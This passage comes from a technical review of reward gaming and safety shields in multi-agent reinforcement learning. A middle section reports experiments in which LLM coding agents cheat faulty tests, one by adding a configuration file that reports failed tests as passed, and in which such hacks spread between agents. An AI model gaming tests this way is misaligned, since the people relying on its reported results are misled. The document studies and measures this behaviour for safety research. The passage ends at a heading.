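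Adding up the team's rewards can hide this kind of gain. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) trains four simulated driving agents under a shared limit on the rate of safety events, and measures welfare as the sum of the agents' returns. That sum stays the same if one agent gains 5 points by making another lose 5. The paper also looks at individual agents in one of its other tasks, which can show who loses.

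### Why simultaneous learning hides the problem

In a team, the best choice for each agent depends on what the others do, and this keeps changing while they all learn. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) calculates when it pays for an agent to make a query that is costly to itself but useful to the team. The agent's share of the team's reward must be at least

(w_L + k) / (n × w_T × pⁿ⁻¹).

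Here n is the number of agents, k is the penalty for making the query, w_L and w_T are the reward weights for a correct local answer and for the team's success, and p is the probability that each of the other agents makes its own query. In the paper's main setting, n = 2, k = 0.10, w_L = 0.35 and w_T = 0.50, so the threshold is 0.45/p.

If two agents split the team's reward equally, querying is worthwhile for each only if its partner queries at least 90% of the time. If the partner's rate slips to 85% during training, the agent's best response becomes not querying. The partner then has even less reason to query, and cooperation can collapse. Someone examining either agent alone would see a sensible response to its partner.

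The learning algorithm has trouble telling these causes apart too. Sunehag and colleagues note that an agent may receive rewards that come from teammates it can't see. They cite a 1998 result in which two independent learners could not distinguish each other's exploration from randomness in the environment, and failed on a problem with only three actions each. Similarly, a sudden fall in one car's reward might mean that another car has found an exploit, is trying something new, or was lucky with the traffic.

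Some exploits also need several agents to move together. Suppose the nine drones are in three groups of three, and the team's score at each step is the worst-off drone's number of neighbours minus 2. If one drone leaves to join another group, its two former companions have one neighbour each and the score drops from 0 to −1. If all three move together, the score stays at 0, and it rises to 6 once the last group joins them in a single cluster. The three groups are therefore a Nash equilibrium, because a drone that moves alone lowers the score, but not a strong one, because drones that move together can raise it.

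A tester who varies one drone's behaviour at a time would conclude that the team has nothing to gain by clustering. A short training run might also miss the gain, because if each of three drones independently tries the move with probability 0.05, all three try it at once only one time in 8,000. A longer run, or an algorithm that chooses the drones' actions jointly, could still find it.

### Cheating in teams of language models

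Experiments from late 2026 show how cheating can pass from one agent to another, though they used language models writing code rather than robots or STL. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. The agents were released models and did not train during the experiments.

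Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round. The record was still empty at that point, so they could not have copied a teammate. The team instructions contained an extra sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, and further trials separated its effect from that of being in a team:

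| Agent's situation | Without the extra sentence | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% | 44% (30 of 68) |
| In a team, with an empty record | 6% (4 of 68) | 33% (133 of 408) |

The figures come from three experiments, so small differences between cells mean little. But the sentence accounts for the rise from 7% to 33%, and being in a team does not by itself seem to have increased cheating.

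With the extra sentence in place, agents cheated far more often once the record contained one accepted cheat. The main model, gpt-5.6-luna, went from 44% to 96%. The largest jump was in gpt-4.1, which cheated in 9% of trials without the example and 86% with it, while gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

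When Vaid presented the cheating code as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared under a teammate's name. Much of the copying may therefore come from seeing a method that works and a label that seems to permit it. Rejecting the cheat only partly removed the effect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated.

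To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. The cheating rate among the others rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. As a control, large and small teams worked with an empty record, and only 2 of 314 agents cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail the test also raised the rate, to 14%, so copying does not explain all the cheating in the networks.

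The cheating only sometimes carried over to new problems. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

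### Cheating learned in training

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) started with agents that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Their reward came from a test program with known weaknesses, and they had read about those weaknesses in synthetic documents during earlier training. One agent, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, learned to add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed.

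Other models without this training then wrote code after seeing ten of that agent's passing submissions for other problems. In a separate test, the agent wrote plans for these models to follow. They could revise their code after feedback, and the agent could revise its plan. The control repeated this test with a planner that had not learned to cheat. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak test program and failed a stricter one.

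| Model writing the code | Hacked submissions after seeing the agent's code | Problems with a hack, cheating planner | Problems with a hack, clean planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 40.9% | 0.0% |

Llama never copied the trick from code but often carried it out when a plan called for it, so testing only one route can miss hacks that spread through the other. GPT-5.5 hacked only 0.4% of submissions after seeing the agent's code, but when its first attempt failed and it received feedback, it then hacked in about 25% of cases. As a further control, Hu and colleagues used source agents that had either read the documents or done the reinforcement learning, but not both, and these agents passed on almost no hacks.

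The models rank differently in the two studies. In this one, Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more hacks than GPT-5.5, while in Vaid's experiments every OpenAI model was susceptible and Claude Opus 5.5 was not. The model versions, tasks and instructions all differed, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when hacks should spread along a chain of agents, each of which sees k passing submissions from the one before. While hacks are rare, their share of passing submissions is multiplied at each link by

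R = kθ/u,

where θ is the chance that an agent produces a hack after seeing exactly one, and u is its chance of passing when it sees none. With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, R is 1.25, so a 2% share grows to 2.5% at the next link. On easier problems with u = 0.8, R is about 0.63 and the share shrinks, because honest solutions crowd out the hacks. In their experiments, hacks did become more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard problems, where the hacked code also picked up more persuasive comments justifying the trick.

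A hacking agent can gain influence over a team even if no other agent copies it. When an orchestrator could choose among four coders based on their past work and test results, several orchestrator models picked the hacking agent more often than they picked a clean version of the same agent.

Separate verifier agents, which accepted or rejected each submission, blocked most hacks, but even the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. When Hu and colleagues instead asked the coding agents to review their own work, every model they tested hacked less often, though most still hacked on some problems.

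## Which changes to the reward reduce the gaming, and what do they leave open?

These failures have different causes, so no single change to the reward prevents them all. A designer can reward the team for meeting the specification rather than for the margin by which it does so, prevent a high score on one requirement from making up for failure on another, credit each agent only for its own part, or keep the team close to behaviour that people already trust.

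### Rewarding satisfaction instead of margin

A reward machine is a finite-state device that tracks progress through a task and issues rewards based on its current state. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai build one from an STL formula. They first translate the formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton. Its locations stand for stages of the task, and its clock can restart when it moves between them. The agent chooses which branch to follow at an "or" in the formula. The automaton splits into copies at an "and", and every copy has to succeed.

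The policy takes the current locations and clock readings as inputs, so they serve as its memory. The agent earns a small reward r at each step in an "accepting" location, roughly one where no task is outstanding, and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting locations and 1 − r² in the others. An agent that is always in an accepting location therefore gets

r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1,

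which is the highest possible return.

Take the earlier task "visit A within 60 steps, then B within 10 steps of that", with r = 0.1:

| Step | Event | Location | Clock | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts | Looking for A | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | The drone is at A and commits | Looking for B | restarts at 0 | 0 |
| 24 | The drone is halfway to B | Looking for B | 4 | 0 |
| 27 | The drone is at B | Done (accepting) | 7 | 0.1 |
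| 28 onwards | Anything | Done (accepting) | not needed | 0.1 per step |

When the drone is halfway between the two sites, the policy can use the automaton's location to decide which way to turn and the clock to work out how much time is left. On a visit to A, the drone can commit, which means counting that visit, or wait for a later one. If it commits at step 20 and reaches B at step 31, the clock reads 11, the automaton moves to a "failed" location, and the reward stays at 0.

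Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Their proof requires the full reward at every step. The drone can earn that for "always stay clear of the trees", but not for this task, because it earns nothing before it reaches B. The run in the table satisfies the formula, but its return is 0.99²⁷, or about 0.76. With r = 0.01 the return would be 0.997, and the theorem still wouldn't apply because the return would be below 1.

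A return below 1 can still give a lower bound on the success rate. Failed runs earn 0 in this task, so by Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's bound, a policy that averages 0.76 must succeed at least 76% of the time. The paper describes the return as such a lower bound when it discusses "or" choices. But at an "and", the reward is an average over the copies, and the bound can fail. Suppose a drone must always stay clear of the trees and eventually reach a site. If it never leaves base, one of the two copies is always in an accepting location, so the return is 0.5 even though the satisfaction probability is zero. Suppose that when it flies, it reaches the site in 40% of runs and crashes soon after take-off in the rest. With a very small r, the return from flying is only about 0.4, so training favours staying at base. This is a constructed case, and it can't arise if some policy satisfies the whole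 formula almost every time, because that policy then has the highest return.

Margins also come back into the reward in a limited form. The main version of the machine treats each inequality as true with a probability that depends on its margin, as if the sensors were noisy. In the paper's worked example, this probability is 0.5 plus the margin, cut off at 0 and 1. Recall the drone that always clears the trees by a margin of 0.1 (policy A) and the one that clears them by 2 in 60% of runs but violates the requirement by 1 in the rest (policy B). If one moment decides each run, the rewards compare as follows:

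| Reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected robustness | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Machine with softened inequalities | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Machine with exact inequalities | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Softening limits how much a large margin can earn, but only the exact version ranks the policies by satisfaction.

In the experiments that compared the machine with robustness rewards, both versions met the simpler formula in every test run after fairly little training, and the harder one in nearly every run. The results cover five random starts and 400,000 training steps per task. The experiments test the machine more than the theory, because Bozkurt and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in every location. They also smoothed the learning curves with a filter that keeps the best of neighbouring results, which hides brief collapses in any of the methods.

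The machine's memory is also limited. Each open deadline may need its own entry, and the experiments allowed 50 entries. The machine drops any entries beyond that limit, along with the reward attached to them.

A loophole in the formula itself remains open. If the formula is "whenever a drone detects fire, two drones arrive within 60 seconds", a team that looks only at bare rock never detects fire, so it never has a task outstanding. With exact inequalities it gets a return of 1, and the guarantee correctly certifies that it satisfies the formula. A team that responds to fires gets a lower return, even if it is always on time, because one copy of the automaton is in a non-accepting location while the drones are on their way.

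Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) argue in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that automatic translation tends to produce large automata that obscure the task. In their framework, the designer instead builds a small machine by hand and uses short STL formulas to trigger its transitions. A formula can also end the run when it detects that the agent is stuck. For the earlier drone, which lost 2 points for each step it hovered at a wall, ending the run early would raise the total reward for hovering unless it carried a penalty. If there are several machines, the framework adds their rewards using hand-set weights, so success in one can again make up for failure in another.

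### Keeping requirements from buying one another off

Constrained training replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts itself. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, consider an agent that should satisfy a formula while using as little fuel as possible. If J is the return for saving fuel and J_STL is the return from rewards based on the formula, the problem is to

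maximise J subject to J_STL ≥ l,

where the designer chooses the threshold l. The learning algorithm turns this into a single objective,

J + κ(J_STL − l),

and changes the multiplier κ during training. When J_STL is below the threshold, κ rises and the formula counts for more. When J_STL is above it, κ falls. For example, if κ is 2, the threshold is −1 and the policy's J_STL is −3, an update with step size 0.1 raises κ to 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.2. The pressure keeps growing until the policy meets the constraint, so a large saving in fuel can't permanently pay for falling short.

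Two neural networks estimate the two returns separately. Training begins with the formula's reward alone, because an agent that also tries to save fuel from the start may rarely experience a run that satisfies the formula. Ikemoto and Ushio warn that switching to the full objective can temporarily destabilise learning, and suggest switching gradually if that happens.

However, the constraint applies to the average return, not to the probability of satisfying the formula. The method uses the reward from Aksaray and colleagues. For an "always" formula with a large β, this reward is −1 for each stretch of the run that violates the inner formula and close to 0 for each stretch that satisfies it. Ignoring discounting, a policy that violates one stretch in every run has a J_STL of about −1. A policy that violates ten stretches in 10% of runs and none in the others has about the same J_STL. The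 first policy never satisfies the whole formula and the second does so 90% of the time, but a threshold of −1 doesn't distinguish between them. If violations save fuel, training also favors policies that violate the formula as much as the threshold allows. The method therefore addresses the trade-off between fuel and the formula, but the formula's average reward can still be a poor measure of how often it is satisfied.

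Another approach is to rank the requirements in a rulebook, a set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked. In *From STL Rulebooks to Rewards*, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) score each STL rule in a rulebook separately, then combine the scores into one reward that respects the priorities.

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, develop a similar idea with a simpler requirement language in place of STL. They put safety first, then a single target, then comfort. For a car on a track, these might be avoiding the walls, finishing a lap and steering smoothly. The car earns 1 whenever it is at the target, and a safety violation ends the run. It also earns a shaping reward at each step, equal to the change in a potential:

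potential = sum over requirements of (own score × scores of all higher-ranked requirements).

Safety scores are 0 or 1, while target and comfort scores range from 0 to 1. With one safety rule and two comfort rules, a safe car with a target score of 0.5 and full comfort has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the car breaks the safety rule, everything is multiplied by 0 and the potential drops to 0, so comfort can't compensate for a crash.

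The order between target and comfort is less strict. If the same car raises its target score to 0.9 but loses all comfort, its potential falls to 1.9, so the shaping reward alone would discourage that progress. Berducci and colleagues state that this does not affect the final result, because a policy that is optimal with the shaping is also optimal for the target reward alone. The shaping rewards over a whole run add up to the last potential minus the first, so their claim holds as long as the potential has the same value at the end of every run.

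That result rules out the parked car in the traffic jam as an optimum, since a car that never reaches its destination never earns the target reward. It also means that comfort can affect which policy training finds, but not which policy is best. Safety matters only because a violation cuts off later rewards. Suppose the target is to reach a place and stay there for the rest of a 100-step run. A car that arrives at step 20 and crashes at step 95 collects about 75 points, while one that arrives safely at step 40 collects about 60. In this constructed example, the car that crashes scores higher despite the priority order.

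Berducci and colleagues report faster learning and better comfort than earlier methods in five simulated tasks, and they ran the resulting driving policies on small physical race cars. Their rewards are designed for a single agent, though. Neither a ranking nor a multiplier gives an idle drone an incentive to work if the team's score doesn't depend on that drone's work.

### Paying each agent for its own part

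A difference reward compares the team's score with what it would have been without a given agent:

agent's reward = team's score − team's score with that agent removed or replaced by a default.

Suppose four drones earn one point for each burning area in view of at least one of them, and drones 3 and 4 are watching the same area. The team has 3 points and would still have 3 without drone 4, so drone 4 gets 0. If it moves to a burning area that no other drone is watching, the team has 4 points and drone 4 gets 1. With the shared reward, the same move would raise drone 4's reward from 3 to 4, but the other drones' movements could easily hide that change.

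Counterfactual credit makes a similar comparison, but against the team's expected score averaged over the actions the agent might take, weighted by their probability. Suppose drone 4 is equally likely to stay or move, and the team's expected score is 3 if it stays and 4 if it moves. The average is 3.5, so moving gets a credit of +0.5 and staying gets −0.5. In practice, a learned critic estimates these scores, so the designer doesn't have to rerun the simulation for every alternative.

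Both methods help when an agent is idle because it can't tell what its actions contribute. They don't help when idling is the best choice under the team's reward. A difference reward subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on what the agent does, so when the agent changes its behaviour, its own reward changes by exactly as much as the team's reward, and the agent still prefers the same actions.

In the earlier two-agent game, for example, both agents received 1 if either worked, and an agent that worked lost 0.4. With difference rewards, an agent that idles while its partner works gets 0 instead of 1, but it would get −0.4 if it worked too, so it still idles. The same problem arises when a team is scored on its smallest margin. If three drones have margins of 0.2, 1 and 3, removing the second or third doesn't change the minimum, so both get a difference reward of 0. The second drone would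 still get 0 if its margin shrank to 0.2, so it has no incentive to keep the larger margin. To give it one, the designer has to change the team's score.

Splitting the task gives each agent a different goal instead of a share of the credit. Neary and colleagues (2021) started with a reward machine for the whole team and derived a smaller one for each agent by keeping only the events that agent can observe. In one test, three agents move on a grid with coloured walls. Agent 1 presses a yellow button to let agent 2 through, and agent 2 presses a green button to let agent 3 through. Agents 2 and 3 then press a red button together, which lets agent 1 reach the goal. Agent 1's machine is "press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal", and agent 3's is "wait for green, press red". Each agent trains separately, so it has no active teammate to free-ride on.

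The split preserves the team task if the individual machines, run side by side, are "bisimilar" to the team machine. This means every combined state has a matching state in the team machine, and the same event always leads both to matching states with the same reward.

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need to build the team machine by hand or check this condition. The designer writes the goal in a fragment of alternating-time temporal logic, which can state that a group of agents has a strategy to reach a goal while keeping some condition true. A model checker finds such a strategy in a simplified model of the environment, and their procedure converts it into a team machine and individual ones. Their result depends on several conditions:

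- For every step in the simplified model, the agents have some policy that carries it out in the real environment.
- The strategy gives an agent the same action in any two situations that it can't tell apart.
- Every agent can observe a violation of the condition that the team must maintain.
- Agents' actions never have contradictory effects.

Under these conditions, the individual machines together give the same rewards as the team machine, as long as events follow the strategy. Varricchione and colleagues also bound the team's chance of success. If agent i completes its part with probability Vᵢ, then for n agents with a goal to reach,

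V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1) ≤ team's success probability ≤ the smallest Vᵢ.

If three agents each succeed 90% of the time, the team succeeds 70% to 90% of the time. For ten such agents, the lower limit is zero. Each Vᵢ is agent i's success rate when all the agents act together. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time in solo training might do worse when its teammates get in its way, and the bound doesn't account for that loss.

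In the button task and in a ten-agent meeting task, the automatically built machines worked about as well as Neary and colleagues' hand-built ones. Agents also learned a 25-agent version, but the model checker took 23 hours to find the strategy. In a continuous pursuit task, two agents trained on individual machines learned to catch three targets in the required order, while a centrally trained pair never succeeded. The centrally trained pair also lacked a reward machine to record its progress, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting the task.

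The logic has no clock times or margins, so it can't express "within 60 seconds", and the theorems don't cover the clocks in an STL reward machine. The machines also enforce one particular strategy. In an office task, the synthesised machine required the agent to fetch the mail before the coffee, although either order would have worked. An agent's machine also records only the events it lists, so if cutting in front of another car isn't one of them, the agent loses no reward by doing it.

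### Staying close to a trusted policy

All of these methods leave the formula unchanged. If the formula is wrong, one option is to limit how far training can move the policy from one that people already trust, such as a fixed patrol route. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, does this by penalising differences in the states the two policies visit rather than in their actions, because a small change in actions can take an agent to very different places.

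The reasoning also works for scores of whole runs, which is what STL needs. Suppose that under the trusted policy, the formula's score and the designer's purpose have a positive correlation c. The formula's score then consists of a part that follows the purpose and a remainder that is unrelated to it under that policy. Training can exploit only the remainder, and it can't shift the remainder's average far without changing which runs occur. This gives

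gain in purpose ≥ (gain in formula − √((1 − c²) × χ²)) / c,

where each gain is in standard deviations under the trusted policy. χ² measures how much the mix of runs has changed, and is 0 if it hasn't changed at all.

Suppose a patrol finds a fire in half its runs and responds in time in 90% of those. Its purpose is to find a fire and respond in time, which it does in 45% of runs. It satisfies the formula in 95% of runs, because runs without a detection count as satisfied. The correlation between achieving the purpose and satisfying the formula is only about 0.21. The next table subtracts the square-root term from the gain in the formula as a penalty. To keep the arithmetic simple, χ² distinguishes only between finding no fire, responding in time and responding late.

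| Team | Purpose achieved | Formula satisfied | Gain in formula | Penalty | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted patrol | 45% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks at rock | 0% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.98 | −0.75 |
| Searches better | 79% | 99% | 0.19 | 0.67 | −0.48 |

The penalty makes looking at rock a bad choice, but it also rules out the team that searches better. With a penalty one fifth as large, the better searchers would score highest, with 0.06, compared with 0.03 for the team that looks at rock. But the designer would lose the guarantee and would have to know the right penalty size in advance.

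The penalty also grows quickly with the number of agents. If the drones change their behaviour independently, the team's 1 + χ² is the product of each drone's 1 + χ². With χ² = 0.2 for each drone, the team's χ² is about 1.1 for four drones and 5.2 for ten.

No published experiment appears to have combined an STL reward with a penalty for departing from a trusted policy. Some algorithms used with STL, including the one that trained Li and colleagues' robot arm, limit how far a policy can move in one update. But that limit is relative to the previous policy, so over many updates the agent can still end up far from where it started. A penalty relative to a trusted policy prevents this drift, but it doesn't protect against a loophole that the trusted policy already uses. If the trusted policy is a patrol that spends most of its time facing rock, a team that does the same receives almost no penalty.

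## What can a safety shield guarantee?

Changing the reward only discourages violations. A shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces or blocks any that would break a safety rule, so in principle even an untrained policy stays safe. One main kind of shield tests a control barrier function at every step, and the other uses an automaton to work out the safe actions in advance.

### Barrier functions

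A control barrier function h gives each state a number, which is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The shield limits how fast this number may fall:

h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −γ × h(current state), with γ between 0 and 1.

This is the same as h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state). If h is at least 0 now, the right-hand side is too, so h is still at least 0 at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step. The shield solves a small optimisation problem to find the control input closest to the policy's proposal that meets the condition.

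For the distance to the car in front, Wang and colleagues use

h = gap − ( v + (v − v_front)²/(2a) ),

plus a small extra margin. Here v is the car's own speed, v_front is the speed of the car in front, and a is the acceleration limit. Unlike the distance requirement in their STL formula, this also reserves one second of travel.

Suppose a car with a = 5 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s, 66 metres behind a broken-down car. Then h = 66 − (20 + 400/10) = 6. If the shield acts every half second with γ = 0.5, h must be at least 3 at the next step.

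| Acceleration (m/s²) | Next speed (m/s) | Next gap (m) | Next h | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 21.0 | 55.8 | −9.4 | No |
| 0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | −4.0 | No |
| −2.74 | 18.6 | 56.3 | 3.0 | Yes |
| −5 | 17.5 | 56.6 | 8.5 | Yes |

If the policy's action would hold the speed constant, the shield brakes at 2.74 m/s², the gentlest braking that meets the condition. With γ = 1, it would brake at only 1.55 m/s² and have to brake harder later.

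The guarantee holds only if every state in the safe set has at least one available input that meets the condition. A barrier function with this property is called "valid". On ice, the same car might brake at only 1 m/s². The best it could then achieve is h = −1.4, so the optimisation would have no solution.

### Shields computed in advance

Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to compute a shield from a safety formula in linear temporal logic and a finite model of the environment:

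1. Translate the formula into a monitor, a finite-state machine that enters a "violated" state as soon as a run breaks the formula.
2. Pair each state of the model with each state of the monitor, which remembers whatever the formula needs to know about the past.
3. Delete every pair in which the monitor is in its "violated" state. Then delete any pair where every action might lead to a deleted pair, and repeat until nothing changes.
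4. In each remaining pair, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes are all remaining pairs.

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a tree. At each step it can change its speed by one cell per step, up to a maximum of 2, and then it moves. If it is one cell from the tree at speed 2, it will crash even if it slows to 1, so the third step of the procedure deletes that state. If the drone is three cells away at speed 1, speeding up would take it to the deleted state, so the shield blocks that action before a crash becomes unavoidable.

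Any policy used with this shield satisfies the formula, as long as the run starts in a remaining pair. The model has to include every possible outcome of each action, but their probabilities don't matter. For a single agent, the shield also leaves the best safe policy available, because it blocks only actions that could lead to a violation.

Perfect safety may be impossible, for instance if a gust can always push the drone into a tree. Goodall and colleagues also describe shields with a risk budget. Suppose the budget for a run is 5%, and an action would leave the drone with a 2% risk of crashing even if it then flew as safely as possible. The shield allows the action. If the drone then reaches a state with no unavoidable risk, its remaining budget is 3%.

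Probabilistic logic shields, which *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) analyses for teams, make risky actions less likely instead of blocking them, so they lower the risk without putting a fixed limit on it. They multiply each action's probability by the chance that the action is safe, then rescale. If a drone flies forward with probability 0.8 and hovers with probability 0.2, and flying forward is safe half the time while hovering is always safe, the products are 0.4 and 0.2. After rescaling, the drone still flies forward two times in three.

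### Joint shields and separate shields

A joint shield for a team checks all the agents' actions together, and the number of states it must cover grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) measured this growth on a simulated line of cars. Each car chooses once a second to accelerate, brake or hold its speed, and it must stay less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without hitting it. If speeds are even numbers from −10 to 20 m/s and gaps are whole metres, two cars have about 51,000 safe states, three have about 162 million, and ten have more than 10³².

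Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes, and separate shields took 3 seconds.

Earlier researchers tried to reduce the computation without fully separating the agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) splits the state space into parts, each with a shield for the agents currently in it. This scaled better than a single joint shield, but Brorholt and colleagues point out that the advantage is small when many agents interact. *MAMPS* (Zhang and Bastani, 2019) gives each agent a backup policy, such as braking to a stop. Before each step, a central program predicts where the learned policies would lead and switches agents to their backups if they could not recover from there.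 The guarantee covers only runs that start from a stable state, and according to Brorholt and colleagues the method also needs a deterministic environment.

Fully separate shields have a coordination problem. Suppose two robots stand on either side of a doorway that fits only one, so the only danger is that both enter at once. If each shield has to guarantee safety whatever the other robot does, neither shield can ever let its robot enter.

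Melcer, Amato and Tripakis avoid this by choosing the robots' permissions together. Their 2022 method starts from a safe combination, such as both robots waiting, and allows more actions as long as every allowed combination remains safe. One robot may then enter or wait, while the other may only wait. The robots don't need to communicate while running, but the shield fixes in advance which one may enter from that state, and the team might get more reward if the other one entered.

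*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024) reports that the 2022 method needs a model of the environment, a list of unsafe states and full observability, and is safe only if every agent obeys its shield. It also reports that in grid worlds, including one where agents had momentum, shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation, while unshielded agents had thousands during training.

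A 2024 extension handles agents that see only part of the state. In one test, agents normally see one cell around them but can occasionally see five. They can move freely just after a wide look, but as that information gets older they must allow for more places the others might be. A memory of recent observations makes the shields less restrictive but slower to compute. No algorithm can solve the general problem of enforcing safety from local observations without communication, so these methods work only for some tasks. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also reports settings in which agents never collided and still often reached their targets.

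### Relying on other agents' promises

The compositional approach lets one agent's shield assume that other agents' shields keep their guarantees. In the line of cars, a separate shield for a middle car can't exist without such an assumption, because the car behind might ram it, and the damaged car could then fail to keep its distance from the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues number the cars from the back. Car 1's shield guarantees that car 1 never hits car 2, car 2's shield assumes this and guarantees that car 2 never hits car 3, and so on.

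Under Brorholt and colleagues' rule, each shield may rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order. This prevents circular arguments, because if each of two cars is safe provided the other is, it doesn't follow that either is safe. All the cars have the same requirement, so one local shield, computed in 6.5 seconds, was enough for a line of ten. Brorholt and colleagues say that finding the guarantees "is an art", and they wrote theirs by hand.

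In some teams, agents need promises from each other. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, check a whole set of promises, called a contract, together. They start with all joint states in which every promise holds. They then keep deleting any state where they cannot give each agent at least one allowed action such that every combination of allowed actions leads to a remaining state. If the starting state remains, the promises hold from the start and continue to hold as long as every agent takes only allowed actions. Each agent must also be able to work out its own allowed actions from what it observes.

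In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Unless the door-holders promise to stay on their plates, either could step off at any time, so no ordinary set of separate shields enforces this rule. The fallback shield keeps the runner out of the doorways, which is safe but stops it from reaching the goal. A contract that includes the door-holders' promise lets the runner through.

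Three of the six test environments had no ordinary separate shields for the chosen rule. In the largest cases, Adalat and colleagues searched up to 12,001 possible contracts and certified up to 390. During training, a separate algorithm tried certified contracts and favoured those that earned the most team reward. Certification checks the agents' joint states, so the computation needed before training again grows exponentially with the number of agents, though a simplified model can reduce it.

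### Proved safety and measured safety

Wang and colleagues prove that their cars are safe if the barrier function is valid, but 3% of episodes with three cars and 10% with six still included a collision. Several assumptions could have failed:

- **Validity.** They assume that the barrier function is valid but do not prove it. With a = 5 m/s² and no extra margin, a car at 30 m/s behind one at 15 m/s needs a gap of 52.5 metres under their formula. If the car in front brakes as hard as possible, it stops after 22.5 metres. The car behind has 75 metres in which to stop but needs 90. Below 20 m/s the formula leaves enough room for this manoeuvre, so it may not explain collisions in slow traffic.
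- **The motion model.** The shield predicts movement with a simplified model of a car, and the cars in the CARLA simulator may not move exactly as it predicts.
- **The other cars.** When a car changes lane, its shield checks the cars in front and behind in the new lane. Two cars could enter the same empty lane from opposite sides, each with a shield that found no car there.
- **The obstacles.** The safety formula lists distances between the autonomous cars. It doesn't list distances to the broken-down cars, although hitting one would also be a collision.
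- **The starting state.** The proof covers only runs that start inside the safe set.

The optimisation as printed also has an error. It requires only that some control input meets the condition, not that the chosen one does. Taken literally, it would leave a dangerous proposal unchanged whenever a safe alternative existed. This may be a notation error. Wang and colleagues don't investigate what caused the collisions.

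The baselines suggest that the problem was more than a few rare accidents. One row of the results is labeled "MAPPO w/o STL safety shield", which implies that the plain MAPPO and MAA2C baselines had the shield, though the text doesn't confirm this. If they did, the collision rate of shielded cars in the three-car test ranged from 3% to 26%, depending on the training method. A shield that worked as guaranteed would have prevented collisions under every policy.

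Brorholt and colleagues saw no violations when they tested their shielded cars. They ran the tests on the same model they used to compute the shield, so the proof's assumptions held by construction. The absence of violations supports the method and the program, but it doesn't show how the shield would perform on real cars, which might brake less well than the model predicts.

Brorholt and colleagues' comparison with unshielded MAPPO shows what a shield can prevent. The cars' cost was the total distance to the car in front, so driving close together was better, and MAPPO's cars also received a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. The best MAPPO policy had a cost of 16,854, compared with 26,435 for the best shielded policy. When Brorholt and colleagues inspected the MAPPO policy, they found that its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. The penalty didn't prevent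 this because the benefit of driving close outweighed the risk of being penalized.

### What a shield leaves open

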